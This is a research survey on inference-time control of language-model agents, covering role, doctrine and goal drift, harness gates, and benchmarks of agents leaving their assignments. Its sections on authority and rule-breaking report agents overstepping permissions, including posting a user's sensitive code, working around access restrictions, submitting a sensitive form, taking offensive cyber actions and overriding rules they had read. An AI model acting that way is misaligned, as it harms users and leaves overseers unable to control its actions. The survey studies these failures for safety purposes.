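# Inference-time methods for keeping a language-model agent in its role over long missions

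## Roles, doctrines and goals, and where control can act

A language-model agent is a language model that software runs in a loop. In each cycle, the model reads text, produces a message or a tool command, and reads the result. Operators give such agents work lasting hours or days, such as repairing a code base, clearing a queue of customer cases or planning deliveries. Over a long assignment, an agent may stray from the job its operators set, even when nobody attacks it and every tool works. Inference-time control methods aim to prevent this while the agent runs, without changing the model's trained parameters. Some change the wording or position of the instructions, some alter numbers inside the model as it computes, and some stop a command before it takes effect.

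An agent's job has three parts. The role is the agent's function, including what it may and may not do. The doctrine is the set of principles and rules for how to act in that role, whatever the current task. The goal is the outcome the agent has to bring about in its present mission. A mission is one long assignment of many turns, often with tool calls and changing circumstances.

In an invented example, a regional government runs a logistics agent during a flood. The agent's role is to plan and dispatch supplies by road. It may report on aircraft but may not task them, because a separate air cell does that. Its doctrine has two rules: medical supplies go before food, and no convoy leaves without the duty officer's approval. Its goal is to supply six shelters in five days, which takes about 300 turns of the loop.

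An agent can fail at its role, doctrine or goal while keeping to the other two. If it finds an idle helicopter and books it to carry insulin to shelter 4, it has left its role, even though the booking serves the goal and follows the doctrine that medicine goes first. If it gets approval for a truckload of food while urgent medical pallets wait at the depot, it has stayed in its role but broken its doctrine. If it spends day four perfecting the depot's inventory while two shelters run short, it may fail at its goal without breaking any rule.

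### What doctrine means

Doctrine is a military term, and armed forces have long written guidance for situations they could not foresee. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine* (2022) defines doctrine as the "fundamental principles" that armed forces follow when they act towards their objectives, and adds that it is "authoritative but requires judgement in application". An officer therefore may not set doctrine aside because it is inconvenient, but must work out how its principles apply in unfamiliar situations.

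NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine Development* (2019), its manual for doctrine writers, uses the same definition and distinguishes doctrine from policy, which directs what forces are to do and not to do. Shannon Wells, a US Navy commander and former doctrine officer at NATO's Joint Warfare Centre, distinguishes doctrine from the goal, since doctrine covers the "how" of an operation but not the "what" or the "why".

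By that division, the flood agent's rule "medical supplies before food" is doctrine in NATO's sense. If a shelter has spare bandages but no food, sending more bandages would follow the rule but defeat its purpose. The approval rule is closer to policy, because it leaves no room for judgment. An agent's doctrine has to cover both kinds of rule, since the model usually receives them in a single prompt. Unless the writer marks the difference, the agent may weigh the approval rule against a late delivery.

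### Failing at one part while keeping the others

Experiments support the distinction between reaching a goal and staying within one's authority. In *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models tasks that each had an adequate permitted route and a tempting unauthorised shortcut. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed the task in 92.3% of runs and overstepped its authority in 57.1%. Llama-4-Maverick overstepped in only 2.9% but completed the task in only 26.9%. Its low overstep rate is weak evidence of restraint, because an agent that does little has few chances to break a rule. The researchers planted the shortcuts, so the rates measure conduct under temptation and are a poor guide to ordinary use. The oversteps were seldom necessary, since at least one run succeeded without any in 86% of the tasks analysed.

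*CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, found a similar split. The model that best followed prohibitions, with 95.2% compliance on the tasks that included them, ranked 14th of 16 runs in overall success.

*Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) found that agents that broke a rule had usually seen it first. It tested agents in 97 workplace scenarios where they could fully reach their goal only by breaking a rule, and nobody was available to waive it. The rule was in an internal document, and the software pressed the agent to finish. In 98.3% of the resulting violations, the rule had appeared in a tool result before the agent first used the work tools. In 87 of a sample of 98 such violations, the agent had written the rule down before acting. The right outcome in these scenarios was to stop short of the full goal and report. Likewise, in the flood mission,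 if nobody can reach the duty officer on day five, the agent should leave the delivery to the shelter undone and send a message explaining why.

*Mind Your Own Role* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines role overstepping, a departure from role in which an agent does work that belongs to another role. Each role, r₁ to r_K, has a written instruction I. The agent in role rᵢ receives a subtask and its own instruction, and produces a trajectory, the record of its behaviour on that subtask. The agent has overstepped if the trajectory contains behaviour that falls under the responsibilities in another role's instruction. Examples are a code reviewer editing the code and the flood agent booking a helicopter.

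This definition applies only when another role owns the work, so it would not cover an agent that opens evacuees' medical files if no role's instruction mentions them. Cao and colleagues instead define the boundary by what the agent itself is allowed to do, as B = (D, T, S, H): the data it may read, the tools it may use, the scope of the request and the period for which it may act. A single action outside B counts as a violation. The flood agent would exceed its time limit by rerouting trucks on day six.

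### One turn of the agent

*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a model coupled with a harness. The harness is the software around the model. It builds the text the model reads, runs the tools and stores the state of the work. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) points out that updating the harness can fundamentally change an agent's behaviour even if the model is unchanged.

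*Agents' Last Exam* (2026), a benchmark, divides the harness's loop into initialising, building the context, calling the model, deciding on the output, collecting the tool's result and checking for overflow. Suppose the flood agent is at turn 212, on the fourth day, when a request for insulin and food arrives from shelter 5.

At initialisation, before the first turn, the harness wrote the system prompt, which is the set of instructions at the start of the text. Here it contains the role, the two rules, the goal and some guidance on each tool. At turn 212 the harness builds the context, which is all the text the model can read when it produces its next output. The context now contains the system prompt, a summary of the first three days, the recent messages in full and the request from shelter 5.

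The next step is the call to the model. Software splits the context into tokens, pieces of text about the size of a short word, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The model passes these vectors through a stack of layers, often several dozen. The vector it computes for a token at a given layer is called an activation.

Attention moves information between tokens. A layer computes a query vector q for the current token, and has a key vector k and a value vector v for that token and each earlier one. The weight on token j is proportional to exp(q·kⱼ/√d), where d is the length of the query and key vectors. The weights sum to 1, and the layer uses them to take a weighted average of the values. A rule in the system prompt therefore shares a fixed total of attention with whatever text remains in the context from 211 turns.

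After the last layer, the model computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one token, appends it and repeats the calculation for the next. The keys and values of earlier tokens do not change when new tokens arrive, so the software stores them in the KV cache and reuses them. Adding a reminder at the end of the context therefore takes little computation. Changing a word in the system prompt takes more, because the model has to recompute the cached entries from that word onwards.

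At turn 212 the model outputs a tool call that would send a truck to shelter 5, but the harness has not yet run it. Guo and colleagues stress that a proposal differs from an executed action, and that the harness must validate the proposal and, where necessary, reject or repair it. A gate is a check outside the model that can refuse or return an output before it takes effect. Here a gate could check for the duty officer's approval and, if there is none, send the call back with the reason. If the call passes, the harness runs the tool, adds the result to the history and tests whether the context has exceeded a set size. If it has, the harness replaces the older history with a shorter summary, which is called compaction. Turn 213 then begins.

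### Five points where control can act

An operator can intervene in that turn at the following points.

| Point | What the operator changes | Access required |
|---|---|---|
| Written instructions | The wording, order and repetition of role, doctrine and goal in the context | An ordinary API |
| Stored history | What the harness keeps, summarises, deletes or restores | An API and control of the harness |
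| Attention | The weight that instruction tokens receive, sometimes through edits to the KV cache | The model's internals |
| Activations | The vectors at one or more layers, often by adding a chosen direction (activation steering) | The model's internals |
| Output before release | Whether a message or tool call takes effect, goes back for revision or waits for a person | An API and control of the harness |

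An API lets a customer's software send text to a provider's model and receive text back. It normally doesn't expose the model's attention or activations, so anyone who wants to change those needs to run a model on their own machines or get the provider's help. Yang and colleagues, who steer activations, used Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, two small models with downloadable weights.

Some methods act on the logits, after the last activation and before any finished output. *ERGO* (2025) lists these methods, activation edits and the reranking of candidate outputs as ways to intervene on a frozen model. *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of such techniques, sorts them into prompting, manipulation of the model's latent space and decoding algorithms. That scheme suits a single answer, but a mission of 300 turns also requires managing a history and checking a stream of commands, both of which lie outside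 the model.

The five points where control can act differ in how much they can guarantee. Text in the context works only by influencing the model. Neumann, Sargeant and Singh (2026), in *Prompt Governance?*, reviewed 287 papers on system-level instructions and found contradictory claims about what such instructions achieve. They argue that policymakers can regulate the text without regulating the behaviour. Changes to attention or activations act deeper inside the model, but they also influence behaviour without guaranteeing it.

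A gate can do more, because it can block an action whatever the model writes. If the only path from the model to the dispatch system runs through the approval check, no truck leaves without approval. *What makes a harness a harness* (de Macedo, 2026) defines software as an agent harness only if it has at least one control that does not depend on the model's obedience.

Gates, however, suit only a narrow range of rules. Ordinary code can check approval by reading a database field, but "medical supplies before food", applied with judgement, is much harder to reduce to a test. Designers therefore combine several points of control. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026) describes a coding agent with five layers of protection, starting with guidance in the prompt and including limits on which tools the agent can see and scripts that can block a call. The flood agent's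 operators could hide the aircraft-tasking tool and leave the aircraft-status tool in place. This would keep the agent within its role quite well, as long as it cannot email an order to the air cell.

### Drift and adaptation

Drift is an unauthorised departure from the assigned role, doctrine or goal during an interaction. Adaptation is a change of behaviour that new facts or an authorised instruction justify. Because the two differ in the grounds for the change, the agent's conduct alone may not show which has occurred. An agent adapts when it sends its trucks by the northern road because a bridge has washed out, or when it sends food to one shelter first because the duty officer ordered it. It drifts if it gives that shelter priority at the request of a shelter manager, who has no authority over priorities, or if it makes a dispatch without approval because the officer approved the previous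 eleven.

The definition of drift has to include the word "unauthorised" because an agent that adopts a new goal from its operators isn't drifting. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike et al., 2025) defines goal drift as a tendency to deviate over time from the original goal specified in the instructions. Taken literally, that would count such an agent as drifting.

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, tested the opposite failure. Their agents traded stocks in a simulation for 15 steps under a system prompt that told them to maximise profit. The researchers then changed the goal in the system prompt to minimising emissions and ran 10 more steps. GPT and Gemini models switched at once. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, while the version of Sonnet with extended reasoning mostly switched. A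 measure of consistency alone would have ranked the agents that ignored their current instructions highest. Any method that holds an agent steady can cause this failure, so evaluations should measure how much adaptation it prevents as well as how much drift.

### Training and teams

Training shapes the model before the mission. It includes fine-tuning, which adjusts the model's parameters on further examples, and reinforcement learning, which adjusts them according to a reward. Inference-time methods leave the parameters unchanged, although some require a little learning beforehand. Yang and colleagues, for instance, fit a small detector of role overstepping on labelled trajectories before they steer the model. In practice, inference-time methods let an operator make changes faster. If the duty officer hands over to a deputy on day three, somebody can edit the approval rule in a minute instead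 of retraining the model. The two approaches still depend on each other, since the priority a model gives its system prompt over later messages is largely a product of training.

Coordinating a team is a separate problem, which covers how to divide the work, which agent receives what information, and who settles conflicts. Control of a single agent takes the division of work as given and keeps the agent to its share. Much of the evidence on roles still comes from teams. Yang and colleagues ran their tests in ChatDev and MetaGPT, two systems in which several agents write software together, though their steering acts on each agent separately. An agent's role has limits even when there are no other agents. The flood agent would overstep its role by booking the air cell's helicopter even if the air cell consisted entirely of people.

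## How departure from a role is measured and how common it is

Measuring drift from a role requires behaviour to examine and a standard to compare it with. Researchers either put the same questions to an agent at intervals, which they call probing, or examine the messages and actions it produces during its normal work. They may then score this material by computing its distance from an earlier answer, asking a second model to grade it against a rubric (a written scoring guide), or checking it against a list of facts and forbidden actions. Published figures range from almost no drift to failure in most runs, largely because studies count different things.

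### Distance between answers

In *SPASM*, Luo and Laban (2026) measured drift in simulated conversations between two models, one playing a client with an invented personality and the other responding. Before each conversation, they asked the client what principles guided its decisions, how it coped with stress and what motivated it. At set turns, they put the same questions to a separate copy of the model that had the same system prompt and the conversation so far, so the questions did not become part of the conversation.

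An embedding model then turned each answer into a vector. Such models place texts with similar meanings in similar directions, so the angle between two vectors indicates how far an answer has moved. Drift at turn t is

Drift(t) = 1 − cos(E(A₀), E(Aₜ)),

where A₀ is the answer before the conversation, Aₜ is the answer at turn t, and E is the embedding model. The score is 0 if the two vectors point the same way, 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if they are opposite.

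Suppose the flood agent's first answer to "Who approves a convoy?" has the embedding (1, 0) and its answer at turn 212 has the embedding (0.8, 0.6). Real embeddings contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but the arithmetic is the same. Both vectors have length 1, so the cosine is 1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.6 = 0.8, and the drift is 0.2.

An operator can't tell from the 0.2 what changed. Luo and Laban assume that rewording an answer barely moves its embedding, and where that assumption fails, the formula counts a paraphrase as drift. It also counts appropriate adaptation as drift. If the duty officer hands over to a deputy on day three, the correct answer changes, but an agent that still names the officer scores better than one that names the deputy. The formula can also miss real drift, because an embedding model may place "No convoy leaves without approval" and "a convoy may leave without approval"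 close together, since they share most of their words.

The researchers used the formula to test a version of the client in which the software marked each message in the history as the client's own or its partner's, instead of using fixed speaker labels. Across 50 personalities with three conversations each, the change lowered drift by 0.006 to 0.042, depending on the model and the question. The smallest reduction could have been due to chance.

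A separate count of echoing, in which an agent takes over its partner's role, is easier to interpret. An example is a client who came for help but starts giving advice. Human annotators found echoing in 9% to 82% of conversations with the standard transcript, depending on the pair of models, and in none with the relabelled transcript. However, a judge model flagged echoing in 3% to 24% of the relabelled conversations.

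### Persona drift in coding sessions

Judge models still do much of the scoring in this field, including in a large study of long sessions. In *CONTEXTECHO*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 57 real sessions between people and a coding agent, either Claude Code or Codex CLI. At chosen points they copied the agent's context, asked one unrelated question and then discarded the copy. The main analysis used five questions, such as "What's your favorite programming language and why?" A model may reply in a fresh chat that it has no preferences, but pick Python and defend the choice after a long session. Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded each reply from 0 (left the usual assistant manner) to 3 (fully kept it).

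Because a session's length alone might change a model's replies, the researchers also asked each question after filler, meaningless text with the same number of characters and the same turn structure as the real session. The drift gap is the mean grade after filler minus the mean grade after the real session. Claude Haiku 4.5, for instance, averaged 2.23 after filler and 1.40 after the real session, a gap of 0.83.

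On one session of 1,242 user turns, the researchers measured 23 models from ten organisations, each at 12 points except Kimi K2.6, which had a gap of +1.00 at the single point measured. Among the other models, the gap ranged from −0.15 for Cohere's Command R7B, which kept to the assistant manner slightly better after real work, to +0.83 for Haiku and NVIDIA's Nemotron Super 120B. The gap was at least 0.30 in 17 of the 23 models, and neither a model's maker nor its use of extended reasoning predicted the size. Plain factual questions, such as the capital of France, produced no gap in 21 of the 22 models checked. Every model was given a transcript that Claude had produced, so for most of them the gap may partly reflect how readily they pick up another model's manner.

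Across all 57 sessions, Claude Sonnet 5's average gap was only +0.165, and its sign depended on the judge. Five judge models gave averages from −0.116 to +0.166, with a combined average of +0.037, about 1% of the scale. The ranking of models varied less between judges, since every judge placed Haiku and GPT-5.5 above Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Newer models did not consistently drift less. In tests from September 2026, the gap was +1.20 for Claude Opus 5, +0.16 for Claude Fable 5.1 and +0.01 for GPT-6.

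In the 57 sessions, the gap was already present at the first of ten evenly spaced checkpoints and shrank slightly afterwards, rather than growing as it would under slow drift. Shuffled sessions and sessions from unrelated projects had much the same effect as the real history, so the shift seems to come from having any real agent work in the context. Compaction did not undo the shift, as the average gap changed by −0.03 over 169 compactions, within the preset margin for no meaningful change.

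They also tried a remedy while the model ran, the A-anchor, which is an exchange of about 78 tokens inserted once. It reminds the model that it is an AI assistant without aesthetic preferences or opinions about the user, and it gives one example of a bare command as output. In ten sessions, the anchor raised Sonnet 5's mean grade from 1.54 to 2.91, and in a larger sample the effect lasted for at least 100 further messages. Exchanges of the same shape about irrelevant matters, such as unit conversions, raised the grade to between 1.90 and 2.16, so part of the benefit comes from any orderly interruption. Giving the anchor's instruction before the session and again just before the question raised the grade slightly more, to 2.99. The anchor also describes almost exactly what a high-scoring reply contains, which makes the improvement less impressive.

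These grades measure an agent's manner, which can change without the agent leaving its role. For example, the flood agent could name a favourite truck at turn 212 and still wait for the duty officer. The practical problems that Ding and colleagues found were mostly with format. After real work, the four Anthropic models in the 23-model comparison more often broke an instruction to output one command and nothing else. When models had tools and continued the same task, the real history made the details of their next tool call more accurate, probably because it contained the file names and error messages they needed. Although the study is good evidence that long work changes how models talk, it is weak evidence that agents abandon their assignments as a result.

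### Contradicting the record

A more concrete approach is to write down what must stay true and look for contradictions. Ma, Yan and colleagues (2026) did this for interactive stories in *Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?*. Their benchmark has 100 story worlds based on film synopses, in which one model narrates and another plays a character. Each world has a ledger of facts and a fixed set of commitments. A commitment may be a condition that must hold, an order in which events must happen, or an outcome the story must reach. The flood agent's approval rule would be a commitment about order, since approval must come before departure.

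After each turn, an auditing model compares the narrator's text with the ledger and the commitments, and checks that the narrator has responded to the player's action. If a second check confirms a conflict, the run ends. Otherwise the auditor updates the ledger and the story continues, for up to 100 turns. The player makes conflicts harder to avoid, for example by rushing towards a later scene or accusing somebody before there is any evidence.

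GPT-5.2 did best of six models, but only 42% of its stories lasted 20 turns. Contradictions of established facts ended or helped to end 40% of its runs; for other models, the share was as high as 68%. Only 3.5% of all runs reached turn 100 without a conflict. Counting turns gives an advantage to models that advance the plot slowly: GPT-5.2 lasted 32.9 turns on average but covered 9.9% of the plot, while DeepSeek-V3.2 covered 15.4% in 15.9 turns.

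A survival curve falls even if a model's error rate stays constant, so a falling curve doesn't show that the model gets worse as the story grows. If a narrator had a 4.2% chance of a conflict on every turn, 42% of its stories would survive 20 turns (0.958²⁰ ≈ 0.42), and an average run would last about 23 turns. GPT-5.2's runs lasted longer, so its error rate per turn probably fell after turn 20, perhaps because the hardest stories had already ended. The result is still serious for an operator, since even a small constant risk adds up over a mission of 300 turns.

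The player's hostility explains part of the failure rate. With a cooperative player, GPT-4o-mini's average run rose from 22 to 46 turns, and the number of its stories that reached turn 100 rose from 3 to 19. Per 100 turns, factual contradictions fell from about 2.7 to 1.2, and broken commitments from about 1.2 to 0.2. Human experts who reviewed 100 of the audit results disputed four. The choice of auditing model mattered more for commitments, where GPT-4o-mini's conflict rate was 26%, 32% or 41% depending on the auditor.

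### Role-play under attack

*Adversarial Stress Testing of Role-Playing Language Agents using Multi-Agent Evaluation* (Shouqi, Nazly and colleagues, 2026) describes a smaller experiment that tested only hostile users. One model attacked another that played a healthcare assistant, a customer support agent or a financial adviser. When the attacker only tried to talk the agent out of its role, consistency scores were above 0.80 for all three roles. When it used six kinds of attack, including appeals to authority and emotional manipulation, scores were between 0.61 and 0.67. This is a difference between two test conditions, not a decline over time, and conversations in both lasted only ten turns.

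The researchers calculated consistency as 1 − c − 0.1s, with a minimum of 0, where c is the rate of contradictions and s is the number of shifts in tone. Three shifts in tone therefore lower the score as much as a contradiction rate of 30%. Most of the loss came from shifts between a formal and a sympathetic tone, but a healthcare assistant that becomes gentler with a distressed patient may simply be adapting. The score for keeping to the role has a similar weakness because it relies on keywords. One pattern that counted as a forbidden diagnosis was "you have", which also occurs in "you have several options".

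Agents rarely broke their rules in the first three turns and did so more often after the sixth. But the attacker favoured easier attacks in the first three turns, so the experiment can't separate the effect of a longer conversation from that of stronger pressure. The main runs also used Llama 3.3 70B, an old model by late 2026. The results show that agents hold their roles less well against a varied attack, but provide little evidence about long missions.

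### Acting beyond the agent's authority

For an agent with tools, the most direct measure is whether it did something it had no authority to do. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 286 tasks built from 44 documented incidents. Each task has a "contract" that contains the user's instruction, the criteria for completing the task and a list of actions outside the agent's authority. In one task, a user asks for help with a programming error and lets the agent consult a forum. The agent finds the right fix but, in the process, posts the user's sensitive code in a reply from the user's account.

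The researchers ran four models at two levels of reasoning effort in three harnesses, for a total of 6,864 runs. Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of them. The rate ranged from 10.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for GLM 5.3, both at high reasoning effort in OpenAI's harness. A judge model decided whether a forbidden action had occurred, and a human annotator agreed with it on 97 of 100 sampled runs.

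The paper's inference that a user who delegates five tasks can expect one overstep is too strong for ordinary work, because every task is based on an incident in which an agent overstepped and includes some pressure to do so again. However, the judge counted only the actions on each list, so it would have missed other oversteps. *SNARE* (2026) reports almost the same rate, 19.51%, for unauthorised extra actions on harmless coding tasks. Its scenarios were also designed to draw out the behaviour, so the similarity between the two rates is weak evidence of how often agents overstep in everyday use.

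Agents in the benchmark overstepped at almost the same rate with low reasoning effort (19.3%) as with high effort (19.1%). In matched tasks, they overstepped in 17.9% of runs when the action would cause direct harm and 20.8% when it would not, a difference that could be due to chance. Ordinary pressures, such as a tedious approved procedure next to an easy shortcut, led agents to overstep more often (23.5%) than malicious instructions planted in their material (17.6%). Developers have trained models to resist planted instructions, which may explain part of that difference.

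Agents that asked the user something before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest. The simulated user always answered and always refused forbidden proposals, so a busy duty officer might be less effective. The difference may also arise because cautious agents both ask more questions and overstep less. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, describes a similar pattern in about 7,500 runs, where coding agents that proceed freely took more unrequested actions than one that asks before continuing.

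Similar behaviour has occurred on live systems. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) described cases in which Claude worked around access restrictions or submitted a sensitive form on a real website. The company judged the real-world impact to be minimal. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reported that it nevertheless cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

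### Forgetting a rule or overriding it

An agent forgets a rule when the rule stops affecting its choices, either because the text has left the context or because the model fails to use it. It overrides a rule when it considers the rule and acts against it. A reminder may fix forgetting, but it does little to prevent overriding, because the agent has already considered the rule.

Much of the evidence on actions suggests that agents break rules they still remember. Zhang and colleagues stopped each run after five minutes or 35 turns, which left little time for an agent to forget a rule, although some of their tasks buried a limit in a large volume of material. In Lee and colleagues' workplace scenarios, most of the agents that broke a rule had first written it down. An agent that works around an access restriction has usually just been blocked by it.

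Anthropic found a clearer case of overriding in its September 2026 assessment of earlier cybersecurity incidents. Its researchers edited the transcript of one incident to make it plainer that the model was not in a simulation. Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm but still took offensive actions. In the original incidents, the models kept working on their assigned exercises throughout but broke the limits on how to pursue them.

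Many of the oversteps in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark fit neither description. The benchmark was designed so that nothing the agent read would reveal the forbidden action, and the agent had to infer the limit from the request. Agents seem to be poor at this. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) tested Claude Code on paired versions of harmless tasks, with and without a statement of what the user had authorised. Claude Code took unauthorised extra actions in 17.1% of the runs without the statement and in none of the runs with it.

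That result seems to conflict with Lee and colleagues' finding that agents break rules they have read, but the tasks differ. Qu and colleagues' agents could finish the job without the extra actions, whereas Lee and colleagues' agents had to give up part of their goal to obey. Written limits may therefore work well until they keep the agent from reaching its goal. For the flood agent, a sentence that forbids aircraft bookings would probably prevent most bookings made without a pressing need, but it would be less reliable on day five, when a shelter is short of insulin and a helicopter is idle.

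The factual contradictions in the story benchmark, which remained common even when the player cooperated, are the departures most likely to come from forgetting. A researcher could test this more directly with Ding and colleagues' copying method, by copying an agent's context just before it breaks a rule and asking the copy what the rule is. A wrong answer would suggest that the agent had forgotten the rule. A right answer would make it more likely that the agent overrode the rule, but wouldn't prove it, because a model may recall a rule when asked but fail to use it unprompted.

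## Why agents leave their role as the context grows

Unless the harness removes it, the system prompt stays in the context for the whole mission. The flood agent can read the approval rule at turn 212 just as it could at turn 1, so a longer context must weaken the rule in some less obvious way. Researchers have proposed three main causes. The accumulated text may draw attention away from the instructions, the agent may imitate what it finds in its history, or the conversation may pull it towards another manner or point of view. (Compaction can also delete a rule outright, which is a separate problem.)

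### Dilution of attention

Each new token takes a share of the model's fixed total of attention. Suppose the system prompt has P tokens, t tokens have followed it, and the model spreads its attention evenly. The system prompt's share is then

P / (P + t).

If a model attended evenly to every token, a 1,000-token system prompt would receive 50% of the attention after another 1,000 tokens, 9% after 10,000 and 1% after 99,000. Real models don't attend evenly, but a fixed extra weight on the instructions only delays this decline. If each instruction token received ten times the weight of any other token, the prompt's share after 99,000 tokens would still be only about 9%.

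Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) provided early support for this account in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*. They had two copies of a model talk to each other for eight rounds under different system prompts, such as one to reply in French and another to sound joyful. They then went back to each round, replaced the partner's message with a test question and scored the new answer with a short program, such as one that estimates the probability that the text is French. Across 200 conversations, the chat version of LLaMA-2-70B, a 2023 model, drifted significantly from its own instruction within the eight rounds and gradually began to follow its partner's.

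Li and colleagues looked for a cause by measuring attention to the system prompt in a smaller model, LLaMA-2-7B. In the attention head they plotted (one of several units that compute attention in parallel within a layer), the share of attention going to the system prompt dropped sharply from one turn to the next but stayed almost level while the model wrote a reply. If attention were spread evenly, the share would decline smoothly regardless of who was writing. They suggest that a model's own words stay close to what its context already contains, while a partner's words add new material. If so, tool results might dilute an agent's instructions more than its own messages do. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they showed only a correlation between drift and falling attention. They used the idea to design a remedy called split-softmax, which increases attention to the system prompt.

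Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, tested the cause more directly. Xiang gave small models two different prompts, each followed by the same text, and compared the activations in the two runs. Any difference had to come from the prompts. In the deeper layers of trained models, the difference shrank roughly as t^(−α), where t is the length of the shared text and α is between about 0.55 and 0.7. At α = 0.6, ten times as much text leaves about a quarter of the difference. The difference shrank about as fast when the prompts were unrelated sentences as when they differed by one word.

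Xiang also proved that, under certain conditions, the difference in a model with L layers is at most a constant times

P(L + ln t)^(L−1) / t.

The 1/t in the bound comes from dilution, and the logarithm appears because later tokens absorb some information about the prompt and pass it on. But for trained models the constant is so large that the bound is uninformative for texts of the length Xiang measured, at most about 2,000 tokens.

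In the experiment most relevant to the cause, Xiang added a bonus to the attention scores of the prompt's tokens. The bonus grew with the logarithm of the context's length, which would exactly cancel dilution if attention were spread evenly. In a deep layer of a model with 160 million parameters, α fell from 0.65 to 0.25, while an equal bonus on a different stretch of text lowered it only to 0.53. In a small chat model instructed to answer only in French, a bonus half as strong raised the share of long answers entirely in French from 31% to 94%. In eight-turn conversations with a somewhat larger model, the improvement was too small to rule out chance. Xiang thus shows that dilution can weaken an instruction, but the largest model tested had only 1.5 billion parameters, and a mission's context may be fifty times longer than those tested.

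If dilution explained all drift, one might expect drift to keep growing with the context. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, found that it levelled off. They compared open models with GPT-4.1 at each turn by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far two models' predictions of the next token differ. In one task, a model had to keep writing three formal bullet points while the user asked for anecdotes and a chattier tone. In another, it played a customer of a shop or an airline. The divergence fluctuated around a steady level. To estimate that level, the researchers fitted

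ΔD = a + bD,

where D is the divergence at one turn and ΔD is the change by the next. Drift stops changing on average at D = −a/b, which for Llama-3.1-8B was 20.4 without reminders of the goal and 17.6 with them.

Dongre and colleagues interpret the negative values of b as a force that returns the model to its usual level. But numbers that vary at random around a fixed average also give a b of about −1, because a lower value usually follows an unusually high one. Three of the six fitted values lie within 0.05 of −1. Reminders did not always lower the estimated level, which rose from 14.8 to 15.7 for Llama-3.1-70B. The runs were short, with only eight turns in the bullet-point task. They show that drift need not grow steadily, but give little evidence of why it stops.

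A plateau is compatible with dilution because the system prompt loses most of its share of the context early. In the example above, the first 10,000 tokens reduce that share by 91 percentage points, and the next 89,000 by only eight more. Comparing contexts of equal length is a harder test of dilution. In Ding and colleagues' coding sessions, real work changed a model's manner more than filler of the same length, so the content of the context must matter as well as its size.

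### Imitation of the history

A prompt can keep influencing a model through the text the model has already written. Xiang let models write freely and then tried to identify the original prompt from a short passage 512 tokens later. The prompt's language was still recognisable more than 80% of the time, although its details and genre were not. A model that starts in French continues in French because its earlier output is part of its context. The same process could preserve a mistake. If the flood agent's log includes a convoy that left without approval, the agent might follow that example and dispatch later convoys without approval.

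In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) studied this process in a simulated investment fund. The agent managed a portfolio, and its system prompt gave it a goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. At each three-month step, the agent received new prices and used tools to buy and sell stocks. Some stocks suited the assigned goal and others suited a competing goal, such as profit, so the agent's trades showed which goal it was pursuing. The agents ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, all old models by late 2026. Each condition had 20 runs.

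The score for drift through action was

GD = φ_b − φ_e,

where φ_b is the share of the available budget that the agent invested in line with its goal in an undisturbed baseline run, and φ_e is the share in the test run. If the shares were 80% and 60%, the score was 0.2. Negative results counted as 0. A separate score for drift through inaction measured how much of the final portfolio remained in the wrong stocks, again compared with the baseline.

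In the experiments on competing goals, the agent worked for 30 steps while receiving stakeholders' emails and news articles promoting the other goal, none of which ordered a change. When the system prompt simply stated the goal, agents with the profit goal scored between 0.51 and 0.93, and agents with the emissions goal scored between 0.25 and 0.37. A more emphatic prompt, with an instruction to ignore the other goal completely, removed most of the drift.

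Agents drifted again in the experiments on instrumental goals, even though these used the emphatic prompt throughout. The system prompt told the agent to pursue profit temporarily, as a means to its emissions goal, and to switch back when the fund met a set condition. All four models drifted more after longer profit phases, and GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps. The agents were also worse at selling their old stocks than at choosing new ones. A likely reason for the contrast with the first experiments is that agents there could stay on course under pressure by repeating their earlier actions, but here they had to stop repeating them once the temporary task was finished.

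Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best. It never scored above 0 for drift through action in 240 runs, and it drifted only slightly through inaction after a profit phase of 64 steps. The paper's abstract reports near-perfect adherence for more than 100,000 tokens, while the results section gives over 90,000 tokens for the 64 steps. The figures are consistent if the larger one includes the ten steps that followed, since the full run is about 104,000 tokens at roughly 1,400 per step.

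To find out what caused the drift, Arike and colleagues altered the history in three ways. They first replaced the profit phase with a single message of the same length, made up of one repeated token. Drift was much lower than after the real phase in almost every case, and rose only slightly with length. This is evidence against dilution. However, a repeated token may attract less attention than real prices and trades, so equal length doesn't guarantee equal dilution.

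They then restored the user's messages but replaced the agent's replies and tool calls with a sentence of random characters. An agent that copied this pattern would fail to trade at all, which counted as maximum drift. Drift scores rose with the number of nonsense replies and tended to be highest for the models that had drifted most in the original experiment. But most of these correlations were not statistically significant, and the researchers call the result "only suggestive". Copying nonsense is also quite different from adopting another goal.

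The final experiment swapped the histories of the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the worst, GPT-4o mini. GPT-4o mini drifted less when it continued Sonnet's work than when it continued its own, and Sonnet drifted through action for the first time when it continued GPT-4o mini's. Most of the individual differences were again not significant, and a large gap between the models remained. The paper concludes that imitation is the main mechanism, but these tests cannot establish that.

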